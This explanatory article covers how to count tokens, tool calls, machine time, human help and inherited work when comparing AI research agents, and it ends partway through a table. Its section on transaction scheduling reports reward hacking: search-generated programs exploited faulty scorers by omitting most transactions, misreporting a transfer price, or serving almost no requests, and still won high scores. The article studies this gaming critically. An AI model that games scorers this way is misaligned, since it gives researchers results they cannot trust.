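# Counting resources when comparing AI research agents: time, tokens, tool calls, human help, inherited work and search

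## What a research agent does and what a run uses up

An AI research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, proposing experiments, running them and judging the results. Its goal is usually to improve a number, such as the error of a trained model or the speed of a program. Agents differ mostly in how they search. One design keeps changing a single program, another grows a tree of variants, and evolutionary designs keep a population of programs and create new ones from the best. Researchers rank the designs by the scores they reach. But one agent may score higher than another only because it used several times the resources, or because it started from work the other had to do itself. A fair comparison therefore needs a record of what each run used up.

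*Autoresearch*, a loop published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), is about as simple as a research agent gets. The agent receives a small program that trains a language model on one graphics processor (GPU). It changes the program, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 a night.

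Only three files matter. The agent may edit `train.py`, which contains the model and the training procedure. Nobody edits `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes `program.md`, which contains the instructions in plain language. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of held-out validation text, and lower is better. Karpathy chose it because it does not depend on vocabulary size, so the agent can change the architecture and still get comparable scores.

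### One iteration

Each iteration, or pass of the loop, starts with the language model reading the task, the current code and an account of earlier attempts. The model retains nothing between calls, so this material has to be supplied every time by the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and determines what happens next. With autoresearch, the harness is an off-the-shelf coding assistant such as Claude Code or Codex, which the user starts inside the project folder. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also counts error handling, shortening long histories and deciding when to stop among the harness's jobs.

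A model uses input tokens when it reads. A token is the unit in which a model takes in and produces text, and is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, of English, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. The count for a given text varies from model to model. If the harness sends the whole history each time it calls the model, the prompt also grows as the run goes on. In *Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026), a model tuned a classifier's settings in this way, and the prompt grew from about 700 tokens at the first iteration to about 1,900 at the fifteenth. In a second task, the history held full listings of every earlier program, and a single prompt exceeded 80,000 tokens by iteration 40. If the opening prompt has *a* tokens and each experiment adds *h* more, the model reads *na* + *hn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* iterations, so for long runs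 the total rises with the square of the number of iterations.

Next the model chooses a change and writes it out, which uses output tokens. The visible edit may be the smaller part of them, because reasoning models first work through the problem in reasoning tokens, which the user does not see but OpenAI bills as output. In the sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning, leaving 162 for the answer. One response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and an estimate of a run's cost based on the text in its log will omit them.

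To carry out an edit it has written, the model makes a tool call, which is a request to something outside the model, such as a shell command, a web search or a training job. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the steps of this exchange. The application sends the prompt with a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the code, and a further request sends the result to the model, which then answers or calls another tool. An iteration that edits a file, starts the training script and reads the log may need three tool calls, and each result adds input tokens. The tool descriptions also use input tokens, even if the model calls none of the tools.

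Then the experiment runs while the language model is idle. The run now uses processor time, here one GPU for five minutes, and clock time. These can easily differ. Karpathy's five minutes leave out start-up and compilation, so each experiment takes longer than that by the clock. Someone with eight GPUs could run eight experiments at once and use eight times the processor time in the same five minutes. Jabbarvaziri puts Karpathy's first demonstration at about 700 experiments in two days. At five minutes each, 700 runs would take 58 hours, so either the demonstration took more than two days or some runs overlapped. A fixed time limit also makes the result depend on the machine, since a faster GPU does more training in five minutes. Karpathy accepts this and warns that people on different hardware cannot compare their results.

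Finally, the agent scores the change and decides whether to keep it. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, classifies autoresearch as a greedy hill-climber, meaning that it keeps a change only if the score strictly improves and otherwise returns to the best version so far. The decision takes almost no tokens or time, but it uses up one more look at the score. Scores vary by chance, so a change that does nothing will sometimes beat the baseline. If the chance of this is one in twenty, a hundred such changes will produce five false improvements on average.

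Human attention is easy to overlook here because Karpathy designed the loop to run while its owner sleeps. He tells users to disable all permissions so that the agent does not stop to ask for approval. But someone still has to write `program.md`, and Karpathy expects people to keep revising it to find the instructions that bring the fastest progress. A token count leaves out the time spent on this work and on reading the log in the morning.

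### Keeping the record

Every version of `train.py` that the agent trains and scores is a candidate, the general term for a program, model or strategy that a search has produced and scored. Most candidates bring no improvement. Jabbarvaziri reports that the roughly 700 experiments in the first demonstration produced 20 separate improvements. Researchers therefore tend to plot the best-so-far curve, which shows the best score reached so far against the amount of the resource used. If four candidates score 0.70, 0.65, 0.74 and 0.72, and higher is better, the curve runs 0.70, 0.70, 0.74, 0.74.

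The curve separates runs that end level. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, usually gave their agents 30 minutes per task and took the average height of the curve over that budget:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

Here B is the time budget and best(t) is the highest score among the attempts finished by time t, or zero if there are none. With a 30-minute budget, a run that scores 0.7 after 3 minutes and 0.8 after 15 averages (0.7 × 12 + 0.8 × 15)/30 = 0.68. A run that produces nothing until minute 27 and then scores 0.8 has the same best score but averages 0.08.

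The horizontal axis can also show quantities other than time. Zou and colleagues use the number of iterations, and *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens. This requires a ledger, a record of every resource made at the moment the run uses it. The paper's ledger counts the tokens in every model call, including calls that only write notes or check whether an idea is new, and labels each program with the total used by the time it came back. A single run to 600,000 tokens therefore also gives the result at 100,000 or 300,000.

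Even a carefully drawn curve may show a score that the agent was using to guide its search. A held-out test avoids this by using data or a grader that the search never sees, only to judge the final result. In one problem that Xu and colleagues use, the task is to write a program that plans a camera car's patrol route. The search revises the program on 50 public maps, and hidden maps determine the final score. Qin and colleagues score every attempt on hidden data, but only after the run is over, so the agent cannot learn from those scores. Karpathy's loop has a single metric, which the agent sees after every experiment, and its improvements are not checked on a held-out test.

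A run's result can depend partly on inherited state, which is anything the run starts with that earlier work produced, such as code, notes, skills, memory or a tuned harness. When Qin and colleagues let an agent continue from one task to the next, it keeps its session history, files and earlier results, whereas a reset agent starts with an empty workspace. Inherited state can take a lot of resources to produce. The rules of an agent called AIDE² came from a program that rewrote itself for about eight days, and Xu and colleagues point out that the agent's budget excludes the resources used during those days.

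### Two questions a comparison may ask

Someone comparing two agents may want to know which performs better with the same resources. A researcher testing a new search method has to ask this, because otherwise any gains from extra resources would be credited to the method. A company choosing a product, or a laboratory trying to set a record, may instead want to know which system gives the best result, regardless of the resources it uses. The model, harness, inherited state and budget are then all part of what is being compared, so they don't need to be equal.

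The same score can be useful to someone choosing an agent and misleading to someone comparing models. Zhang and colleagues cite results for the model Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test made of programming tasks: 45.9% under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. A buyer who cares only about results can take the higher figure at face value because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes, a test of an agent measures the harness and the model working together. For the same reason, it is a mistake to treat 55.4% as a fact about the model alone and compare it with another model's score from a different harness. Zhang and colleagues accept two remedies. Experimenters can run every model in the same harness, or they can vary models and harnesses in a grid and report how much of the spread in scores comes from each. Neither remedy equalises spending, because two models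 in the same harness can still differ widely in how many reasoning tokens they use.

The question about equal resources also has no answer until somebody picks a unit, because a run uses several resources at once and there is no natural way to convert one into another. Zou and colleagues picked the step, which they define as one execution of the task's validation command, and gave each of six agents 100 steps per task. They did not count model calls for thinking up ideas, keeping a journal or editing code. By this measure, the tree-search agent AIDE and the evolutionary agent OpenEvolve used equal resources. AIDE used nearly twice the tokens, 1.74 million against 0.93 million per run, but slightly less clock time, about 27 hours against 29. It also had the better average improvement, 0.178 against 0.151 on the benchmark's common scale. AIDE therefore did better for equal steps, and seems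 to have done better for equal hours. The final scores don't show which did better for equal tokens, since OpenEvolve stopped after using just over half as many tokens as AIDE.

Money works fairly well as a common unit for tokens and rented processors, but it doesn't account for deadlines. Xu and colleagues put 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about four dollars, though input, cached input (text the provider has already processed in an earlier request) and output can all have different prices. According to OpenAI, a model with a lower price per token may still cost more for the whole task, because models split the same text differently and write different amounts. Reporting only dollars also makes it hard for others to redo the comparison when prices change.

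### Three kinds of count

The most familiar count covers the tokens, tool calls, processor time, clock time and human attention that a run uses. Anything the run started with, such as a tuned harness or a library of notes, needs a separate entry. The resources that went into making it were used earlier, perhaps by somebody else, and many later runs may benefit from it, so there is no single correct amount to add to any one run's total.

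The trial count is the number of candidates scored before someone chose the one to report. It indicates how much luck may have helped and has little to do with expense. An agent can try a thousand trading strategies on past market data for very little money, and the best of them will look profitable even if none has any merit. An accurate record of that run's spending would show a small total, but a reader would also need to know how many strategies the agent tried.

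## Why equal iteration counts are not equal budgets

Researchers who compare search methods usually give each method the same number of iterations, with good reason. Zou and colleagues built FML-bench to find out how much the search strategy matters, so they held as much else fixed as they could. Six agents worked on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, all using GPT-5.4. A shared code editor replaced each agent's own, so the agents decided only what to try next. Every run ended after 100 steps, with each validation run counted as one step.

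An equal iteration count gives every agent the same number of attempts and chances to benefit from a lucky score. Agents don't lose attempts by planning at length. The budget also doesn't depend on prices or the speed of a provider's servers, so another laboratory can repeat the comparison a year later.

Counting steps is most reasonable when running the experiments costs far more than running the model. On FML-bench, one validation run can take up to 40 minutes on a GPU, and a full run lasted 27 to 32 hours on average, depending on the agent. Average token use ranged from 0.93 million for OpenEvolve to 2.29 million for The AI Scientist v1, an agent that lists ideas and tests them one by one. At $4 per 600,000 tokens, the figure Xu and colleagues give for a different model, those tokens would cost about $6 to $15. Thirty hours on a GPU at an assumed $2 an hour would cost $60. The larger expense,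 GPU time, would therefore be nearly the same for every agent, even though token use differed by a factor of 2.5.

Zou and colleagues also found no correlation between the tokens a run used and the improvement it reached (ρ = −0.005 over 324 runs). This is weaker evidence than it seems that the difference in tokens is harmless, because it doesn't show how OpenEvolve would have done with as many tokens as The AI Scientist v1 used for 100 steps. With that many, OpenEvolve might have run for more than 200. More steps may well have helped some agents, since Autoresearch found its best version at step 91 on average, close to the end of the budget, while The AI Scientist v1 found its best at step 49. Zou and colleagues list the fixed step budget as a limitation because it may have affected the ranking.

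*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) chose a unit of budget to suit each task. It gave each method $20 of model use for mathematical problems, where a short program can check an answer. For designing scaffolds, which are programs that chain model calls together, it limited the number of evaluations, because testing a scaffold itself takes many model calls. It limited clock time for machine-learning competitions. An evaluation count would be a poor choice for the mathematical problems, because the model accounts for most of the expense there and the number of tokens in an iteration can vary widely.

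### How history adds up

Part of that variation comes from the history in the prompt. The earlier formula for input tokens also gives a run's total if the fixed part, here *c* tokens per iteration, includes the reply as well as the opening prompt. Each iteration adds *h* tokens of history, so iteration *k* carries (*k* − 1)*h*. Over *n* iterations the total is

T(n) = nc + h(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = nc + hn(n − 1)/2

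With *c* = 5,000, *h* = 300 and *n* = 100, the fixed part comes to 500,000 tokens and the history to 1,485,000, for a total of 1,985,000. An agent that kept no history would use 500,000. The hundredth iteration uses 34,700 tokens, nearly seven times as many as the first. History makes up more than half the total in any run of 35 iterations or more, and going from 100 iterations to 200 multiplies the total by 3.5. If each history entry were a full 3,000-token program instead of a 300-token note, the same 100 iterations would use 15.35 million tokens.

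*Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for ordinary conversations where the software resends the whole history each turn. The formula also fits measurements from Jabbarvaziri's classifier task, where each experiment added roughly 86 tokens to a prompt that began at about 700. For 15 iterations, it predicts a total of 19,500 input tokens, and the measured total was 19,885.

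That task needed one model call per iteration. An agent that makes *m* calls per iteration sends the history with each, so its history term is about *m* times as large. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) studied 600 published runs of coding agents and found that the number of turns (each a model call together with its tool calls) explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the average size of the tool outputs explained 4%. Two agents can take very different numbers of turns to produce one scored candidate each.

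The token total also depends on how a researcher divides the iterations into runs. One run of 100 iterations uses 1,985,000 tokens in the example, but five separate runs of 20 use only 785,000, because each starts with an empty history. The number of runs can also change which method wins. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods on a task called Cloudcast. EvoX came last when each method had a single run of 200 iterations, but first when each had forty such runs and kept the best result.

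### Shortening the prompt

Jabbarvaziri redesigned the autoresearch loop so that the prompt stops growing. The harness keeps the full record outside the prompt and sends the model a summary with the best score, the last five experiments and some notes on strategy. It also cuts the conversation to its 20 most recent messages. On the classifier task, this lowered average use over 15 iterations from 24,465 tokens to 2,492. On a second task, speeding up a slow Python function over 40 iterations, use fell from 1,275,309 tokens to 626,702. The final speedups on that task were similar, at 1.91 times with the short prompt and 1.87 times with the long one.

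The twofold saving on the second task is easier to believe than the nearly tenfold saving on the first. The short-prompt agent supposedly read 1,317 input tokens over 15 iterations, or fewer than 90 per iteration. That is hardly enough for a summary of five experiments, since each experiment had added about 86 tokens to the long prompt. Both results also come from one small model and three repetitions, and the token counts are estimates. The new design was also slower on the classifier task, taking 373 seconds instead of 116. Still, two versions of one agent ran for the same 40 iterations and reached about the same result, but one used twice as many tokens as the other.

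A shorter prompt can cost more money. Providers charge less for cached input, but only for the part of a prompt that exactly matches the start of the previous one, so cutting text from the middle of an agent's history means paying full price for everything after the cut. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, tested the effect on two coding agents by deleting old reasoning, old tool output or both. When the last two turns stayed intact, the agents usually solved about as many tasks as before, but they often reread files to recover deleted text. With all input priced equally, these deletions lowered the estimated cost in 26 of 42 evaluations. With cached input at a tenth of the normal price, they lowered it in none and significantly raised it in 26.

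Caching also makes a long history much cheaper than its token count suggests. In Kumar's simulation, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache under near-ideal conditions, so charging them all at the full rate overstates the cost about sevenfold. In the example above, if the harness only added to the end of its history, the 1,485,000 history tokens would cost about as much as 175,000 tokens at the full rate. The cost still rises with the square of the number of iterations, but from a much lower level. Jabbarvaziri's summary changes at every iteration and may lose some of the caching discount, which would make the saving in money smaller than the saving in tokens.

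### Program search recounted in tokens

An evolutionary search usually sends the model only the program it is changing and a few others from its archive, not its whole history. Each program sent still makes the next one more expensive to generate, as Xu and colleagues point out. Comparisons nevertheless tend to count iterations. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave every open-source method 100 iterations. *AdaEvolve* (2026) allowed 100 iterations on 13 of its 185 problems and 50 model calls on each of the others. Both papers introduce methods that make extra model calls when progress stalls. AdaEvolve asks a model for new tactics, and EvoX asks one to rewrite the rules for choosing which programs to build on.

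Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured what an iteration count leaves out. They ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks with the model GPT-5 mini. Two tasks are geometrical. One is to pack circles into a square, and the other is the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. The other three tasks concern computer systems. PRISM is a scheduler for serving language models, Cloudcast plans cheap data broadcasts, and the last task is to schedule database transactions. They ran each method on each task 40 separate times, with 200 iterations per run, for a total of 600 runs.

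For comparison, the researchers also had the model write 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone. They call each of these independent programs a sample and each program from an evolutionary search a proposal. The table gives the average number of tokens per proposal and, in the last column, the ratio of tokens per proposal to tokens per sample.

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve | Proposal ÷ sample |
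|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 22,813 | 23,920 | 37,573 | 4.6 |
| Heilbronn | 17,990 | 22,265 | 34,121 | 6.0 |
| PRISM | 16,252 | 15,611 | 26,713 | 4.8 |
| Cloudcast | 24,937 | 35,879 | 38,649 | 5.8 |
| Transaction scheduling | 32,935 | 37,284 | 32,479 | 7.2 |

A proposal uses between about 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve uses 1.9 times as many tokens as OpenEvolve when both make the same number of proposals. An independent sample uses only 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, so comparing equal numbers of proposals and samples gives evolution about six times as many tokens. The main reason is the longer prompt. A sample needs only the task description, while a proposal also needs the program to be changed and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. Retries and extra calls for steering add more tokens, and a proposal took 1.3 to 1.8 model calls on average.

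No fixed conversion rate could make iteration counts comparable, because the systems' relative token use per proposal varies by task and model. AdaEvolve uses the most tokens per proposal on four of the tasks and the fewest on transaction scheduling. On circle packing, an AdaEvolve proposal uses 1.6 times as many tokens as an OpenEvolve proposal with GPT-5 mini and 2.7 times as many with Claude Haiku 4.5.

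Like Xu and colleagues, Oved and colleagues replotted each run to show the best result so far against tokens used. They didn't have to rerun the searches because their logs recorded the number of tokens in every model call and when each program appeared.

Oved and colleagues then compared evolution with sampling at a given token budget. For example, if the budget is 30 million tokens and each proposal uses 30,000 and each sample 5,000, sampling produces 6,000 programs and keeps the best. Evolution gets about 1,000 proposals, which could be split into five runs of 200 iterations or ten runs of 100. They calculated the expected best score for each number of runs and used the highest. A researcher would have to choose the number of runs in advance, so this favors evolution slightly.

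The next table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's, first with equal numbers of proposals and then with equal numbers of tokens. A value above 1 means evolution did better. The figures exclude programs that exploited faults in the scoring.

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31 → 1.27 | 1.33 → 1.28 | 1.32 → 1.23 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02 → 0.99 | 1.05 → 1.05 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
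| Circle packing | 1.02 → 1.01 | 1.04 → 1.04 | 1.04 → 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03 → 1.02 | 1.04 → 1.04 | 1.03 → 1.02 |
| PRISM | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

When token budgets are equal, evolution leads by 23 to 28% on Heilbronn and by at most 5% everywhere else. Sampling is slightly ahead of OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 1.12, so either could be better.

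Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin that justifies evolutionary search is often an accounting artefact, but their figures support a weaker claim. The average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's fell only from 1.085 at equal proposals to 1.069 at equal tokens. Evolution's lead was already 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs at equal proposals, compared with 12 at equal tokens. Sampling had almost stopped improving, so it gained little from six times as many attempts, and the large error in the budget mattered much less. The last doubling of the number of samples raised sampling's best score by less than 0.5% on three tasks, by 1.4% on Heilbronn and by 3.6% on Cloudcast.

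The budget unit may matter more for the ranking of the evolutionary methods. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve ranks second when the methods get equal proposals and last when they get equal tokens, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the order.

Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern with a budget in dollars. They compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. ShinkaEvolve's score was only about 0.15% higher on circle packing, but about 7% higher on Heilbronn. A second simple method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, beat both methods on Heilbronn and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the individual results are uncertain.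 But both studies suggest that building on earlier programs helps on Heilbronn, and in this one, choosing those programs at random was enough to get the benefit.

### A fivefold lead from 3 of 300 transactions

Before Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs, the largest advantage in their data was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best sample. The task is to order database transactions so that they all finish as early as possible. It has three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the whole schedule takes.

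In the companion paper, Oved and colleagues explain how the program got its score. The validity check confirms that a schedule doesn't repeat a transaction, but not that it includes every transaction. AdaEvolve's winner scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. Its makespan was 46, which gives a score of 21,277. The best program that scheduled everything had a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's winner exploited the same flaw but left out only about 45 transactions.

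Counting tokens did not expose the exploit. AdaEvolve's advantage ratio was 5.06 at both equal proposals and equal tokens, because its search had found the exploit early, using few tokens. The researchers had to rerun the programs and count the transactions. They credited each run with its best program that scheduled all 300, and dropped three runs in which programs using the exploit had filled the top of the archive. At equal tokens, AdaEvolve's advantage then fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04, since all its winning programs had scheduled every transaction.

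Evolutionary search spreads such a fault easily because it keeps building on the highest-scoring programs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit. Two other scorers also had faults. The Cloudcast scorer accepted a program that misreported its own transfer price, and removing that program lowered EvoX's ratio on Cloudcast from 1.08 to 1.05. The PRISM scorer accepted servers that answered only 2% of requests. Such servers had the best score in 22 of 120 runs, but the researchers had already excluded them by filtering on success rate. They found no exploits on the two geometric tasks, where the scorer checks the program's output.

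### Limits of the recount

The comparison at equal tokens covers only the early part of the evolutionary search. The 8,000 samples per task used 28 to 48 million tokens, and Oved and colleagues stopped the comparison there to avoid guessing what further samples would have scored. The evolutionary runs for one method and task used 194 million tokens on average, so the comparison includes only about a fifth of those tokens. At that point evolution was still improving, while sampling had nearly stopped improving. The cutoff therefore favours sampling, and evolution's lead would probably have been greater with a larger budget.

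Results with other models also leave the size of evolution's lead over independent sampling uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two geometrical tasks, where evolution led by 17 to 26% on Heilbronn and 1 to 7% on circle packing. Results differed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, where evolution led by an average of 30% at equal tokens. Its lead on Cloudcast was 53 to 59%, whereas GPT-5 mini had shown almost none. A laboratory using a different model therefore can't assume that independent sampling will do nearly as well as evolution. Gemini's average ratio of evolution's score to independent sampling's was again similar in both units, at 1.31 for equal proposals and 1.30 for equal tokens, although tokens per proposal varied even more, from 16,800 to 65,400.

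Equal numbers of tokens also don't cost exactly the same, although Oved and colleagues suggest multiplying their counts by the current price. Reasoning tokens, which count as output, make up 24 to 47% of the tokens in a sample but on average only 8 to 14% of those in a proposal. If output costs five times as much as input, as Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues assume, the average token in a sample is probably more expensive than one in a proposal. The sixfold gap in tokens would then be smaller in dollars, unless much of the sampling prompt was read from the cache.

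### Counting model calls

A count of model calls includes the retries and steering calls that a count of proposals leaves out, but calls differ in size. *AdaEvolve* used a call count, with 50 calls for each of its 172 problems. A call that carries a long program and part of an archive is larger than one that carries only a task description, and it grows during the run. Oved and colleagues found that tokens per call still varied by a factor of 2.3 across methods and tasks, compared with 2.5 for tokens per proposal. An evolutionary search call used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as a sampling call.

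Equalizing calls instead of proposals also barely changed the results. Evolution's average ratio to sampling was 1.085 at equal proposals, 1.083 at equal calls and 1.069 at equal tokens, so equalizing calls made only about an eighth of the correction that equalizing tokens did. For OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, the ratio was 1.02 at equal proposals and 1.01 at equal calls, and sampling moved ahead only at equal tokens.

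## Tokens, tool calls and machine time: what a ledger must charge

Proposals and model calls vary too much in size to be good units for a budget, as Oved and colleagues' recount showed. Counting the tokens in each call avoids this problem, as long as the record includes the calls that are easy to leave out. Xu and colleagues kept such a record for several kinds of program search and gave each search 600,000 tokens per problem.

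### How a token ledger works

The ledger is a running total. If call *c* has p tokens of prompt and q tokens of reply, with reasoning counted as part of the reply, then after *n* calls the ledger holds

S(n) = (p₁ + q₁) + (p₂ + q₂) + … + (pₙ + qₙ)

The next call may start only if this total is below the budget. Because the check comes before the call, the last call can push a run slightly over the budget.

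When a call returns a program, the harness stamps the program with the current total. As well as the best result at any smaller budget, the stamps give the token price of a tested program:

π(b) = b / N(b)

Here *b* is a budget and N(b) is the number of programs stamped by the time the ledger reached it. Take an invented run with four calls:

| Call | Purpose | Input | Output | Ledger total | Program |
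|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a program | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | A |
| 2 | Revise A | 9,000 | 6,000 | 25,000 | B |
| 3 | Write notes | 4,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 | none |
| 4 | Revise B | 10,000 | 8,000 | 48,000 | C |

At 48,000 tokens, the search has used an average of 16,000 per program. With a budget of 30,000, it would have submitted the better of A and B, after using an average of 15,000 on each. Leaving the notes out of the count would lower the final average to about 14,300.

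In real searches the omissions can be much larger. ShinkaEvolve, the evolutionary system that Gideoni and colleagues also tested, can make extra calls to recommend search directions and check whether a program is new. In Xu and colleagues' version, these calls used a quarter of the tokens. A ledger that left them out would have shown about 457,000 tokens for runs that used 600,000. Finding a first working program can also take many tokens. On one problem, it took 279,000 of the 618,000 tokens in ShinkaEvolve's run. About one in five of its calls for a modified program returned nothing the harness could test, but the tokens those calls used still count.

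### Six searches with the same budget

Xu and colleagues ran their main experiment on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, in which contestants write programs for optimisation problems that have no known exact solution. Each search received the problem statement and five public test cases. Hidden test cases determined its score, which was measured in the contests' performance points. Every search used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran three times on each problem.

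Best-of-N writes each program in one call and never revises it. Sequential refinement revises one program in a single long chain, while independent refinement restarts from the problem statement after six turns. AIDE grows a tree of programs and expands the best one. ShinkaEvolve shows the model a parent program and others from its archive.

Xu and colleagues' own search, FlashEvolve, is the sixth. It works in short attempts of up to six turns, most of which start from the best program found so far. Such an attempt ends after two turns without progress. If it hasn't improved on the best program, the next attempt must try a substantially different algorithm. These rules need no model calls, but FlashEvolve calls the model to write short notes for later attempts. Writing the notes took 6.1% of its tokens in an earlier set of runs.

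The table gives the average number of programs tested per problem, 600,000 divided by that number, and the average score with its standard deviation over runs.

| Search | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 6,300 | 1426 ± 13 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,100 | 1560 ± 22 |
| AIDE | 47 | 12,800 | 1429 ± 19 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 14,600 | 1542 ± 88 |
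| Sequential refinement | 36 | 16,700 | 1458 ± 26 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 22,200 | 1402 ± 72 |

FlashEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve by 140 points and best-of-N by 116. Independent refinement, a much simpler method, did just as well, beating ShinkaEvolve by 158 points and best-of-N by 133. It finished 18 points above FlashEvolve, but with three runs per search, only differences of about 61 points or more can be detected. The 18-point gap also depends on a single problem, where FlashEvolve scored zero in two of three runs because it kept building on a program that passed no tests. Without that problem, FlashEvolve is 3 points ahead.

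Another test isolated the rule of starting from the best program. Attempts that started from it scored 41 points higher than attempts that started from the statement, but with five runs each, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.315). Removing the notes didn't lower the score. Xu and colleagues, who committed to their predictions before each experiment, attribute their method's advantage to refinement itself.

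The advantage of refinement over best-of-N is less certain than the averages suggest. FlashEvolve led by 260 points on the ten problems that Xu and colleagues had used while developing it, but by only 67 on the other 30, which could be chance. On two further sets of problems, its lead over best-of-N was also too small to rule out chance. The choice of search evidently matters more with some models than with others, since all five searches they tried scored within 42 points of one another when Gemini 3 Flash replaced Claude.

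### The price of a program and what the search learns from it

ShinkaEvolve's high token use per program helps explain why it came last. Programs from its archive filled 46% of each prompt that asked for a modified program, so the search could try fewer programs within its budget. In an earlier set of runs with 50 public cases, ShinkaEvolve also gained less from each program. Xu and colleagues gave it 1.2 million tokens, and it tested 47 programs. FlashEvolve tested only 39 with half as many tokens, yet scored 108 points higher.

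This would be hard to see from a count of programs alone. In the first set of runs, where ShinkaEvolve also made its extra calls, FlashEvolve was 13 points behind when each search had tested ten programs, but 241 points ahead with 600,000 tokens each. Some of that change comes from the longer search, since FlashEvolve was already 154 points ahead at twenty programs. The 154-point lead covers only the 11 problems on which every run reached twenty programs, and neither difference at equal program counts is statistically reliable.

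All these results are for Xu and colleagues' adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, which used a single model and a simpler way to compare programs for novelty, and had to write its own first program. It still improved by 54 points when they doubled its budget, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do with several million tokens.

### What equal token totals can hide

The six searches cost different amounts even though they had the same number of tokens. On ten of the problems, at list prices and without caching, 600,000 tokens cost $3.56 for ShinkaEvolve, $4.40 for FlashEvolve and $6.11 for best-of-N. Best-of-N cost more than the other two because output tokens cost more than input tokens, and it writes a whole program in reply to a short prompt. If the prices are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, output made up about 60% of the tokens for best-of-N and 24% for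 ShinkaEvolve.

Comparing the searches at equal dollars would therefore strengthen the case for refinement over best-of-N, because at $4.40 per problem best-of-N could have tested only about 69 programs instead of 96. The order of the two weakest searches, best-of-N and ShinkaEvolve, is less certain. Best-of-N scored 24 points higher at equal tokens, but ShinkaEvolve could have run about 1.7 times as long for the same money as best-of-N and might well have caught up.

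Cached input makes total tokens an even less reliable measure of cost. Suppose two runs each use 600,000 tokens at the same assumed prices, with cached input billed at a tenth of the normal input rate. The first reads 500,000 cached tokens and 40,000 fresh ones, writes 60,000, and costs $1.17. The second reads 240,000 fresh tokens, writes 360,000, and costs $6.12. A ledger that records only total tokens would show the runs as equal, though the second costs about five times as much.

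Comparing token use across different models is harder still. With 600,000 tokens, FlashEvolve tested 40 programs using Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41 using GPT-5.2 and only 21 using Gemini 3 Flash, so Gemini used nearly twice as many tokens per program as Claude. The total doesn't reveal why. Gemini may reason at greater length, or its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, may produce more of them from the same program. Yet Gemini's programs cost less. At the list prices Xu and colleagues give for Gemini, $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, the whole budget costs at most $1.80, or under 9 cents per program, compared with about 11 cents for Claude.

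### Token counts that outsiders can't check

A ledger also depends on accurate counts, and for reasoning tokens the provider is often the only source. Tran and Kiela (2026) encountered this problem in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, which compared single models with teams of model instances, given the same budget of reasoning tokens, on questions that take several steps to answer. For Google's Gemini 2.5 models, they set the budget with a parameter that Google's documentation describes as a guide, not a hard limit. They then compared the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported with the amount of reasoning text it returned, converting words to tokens at a ratio of 10 to 7.

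The table shows the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone on the question set MuSiQue.

| Requested budget | Reported tokens | Visible text, in estimated tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 177 | 26.3% |
| 1,000 | 637 | 354 | 33.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,687 | 359 | 33.8% |

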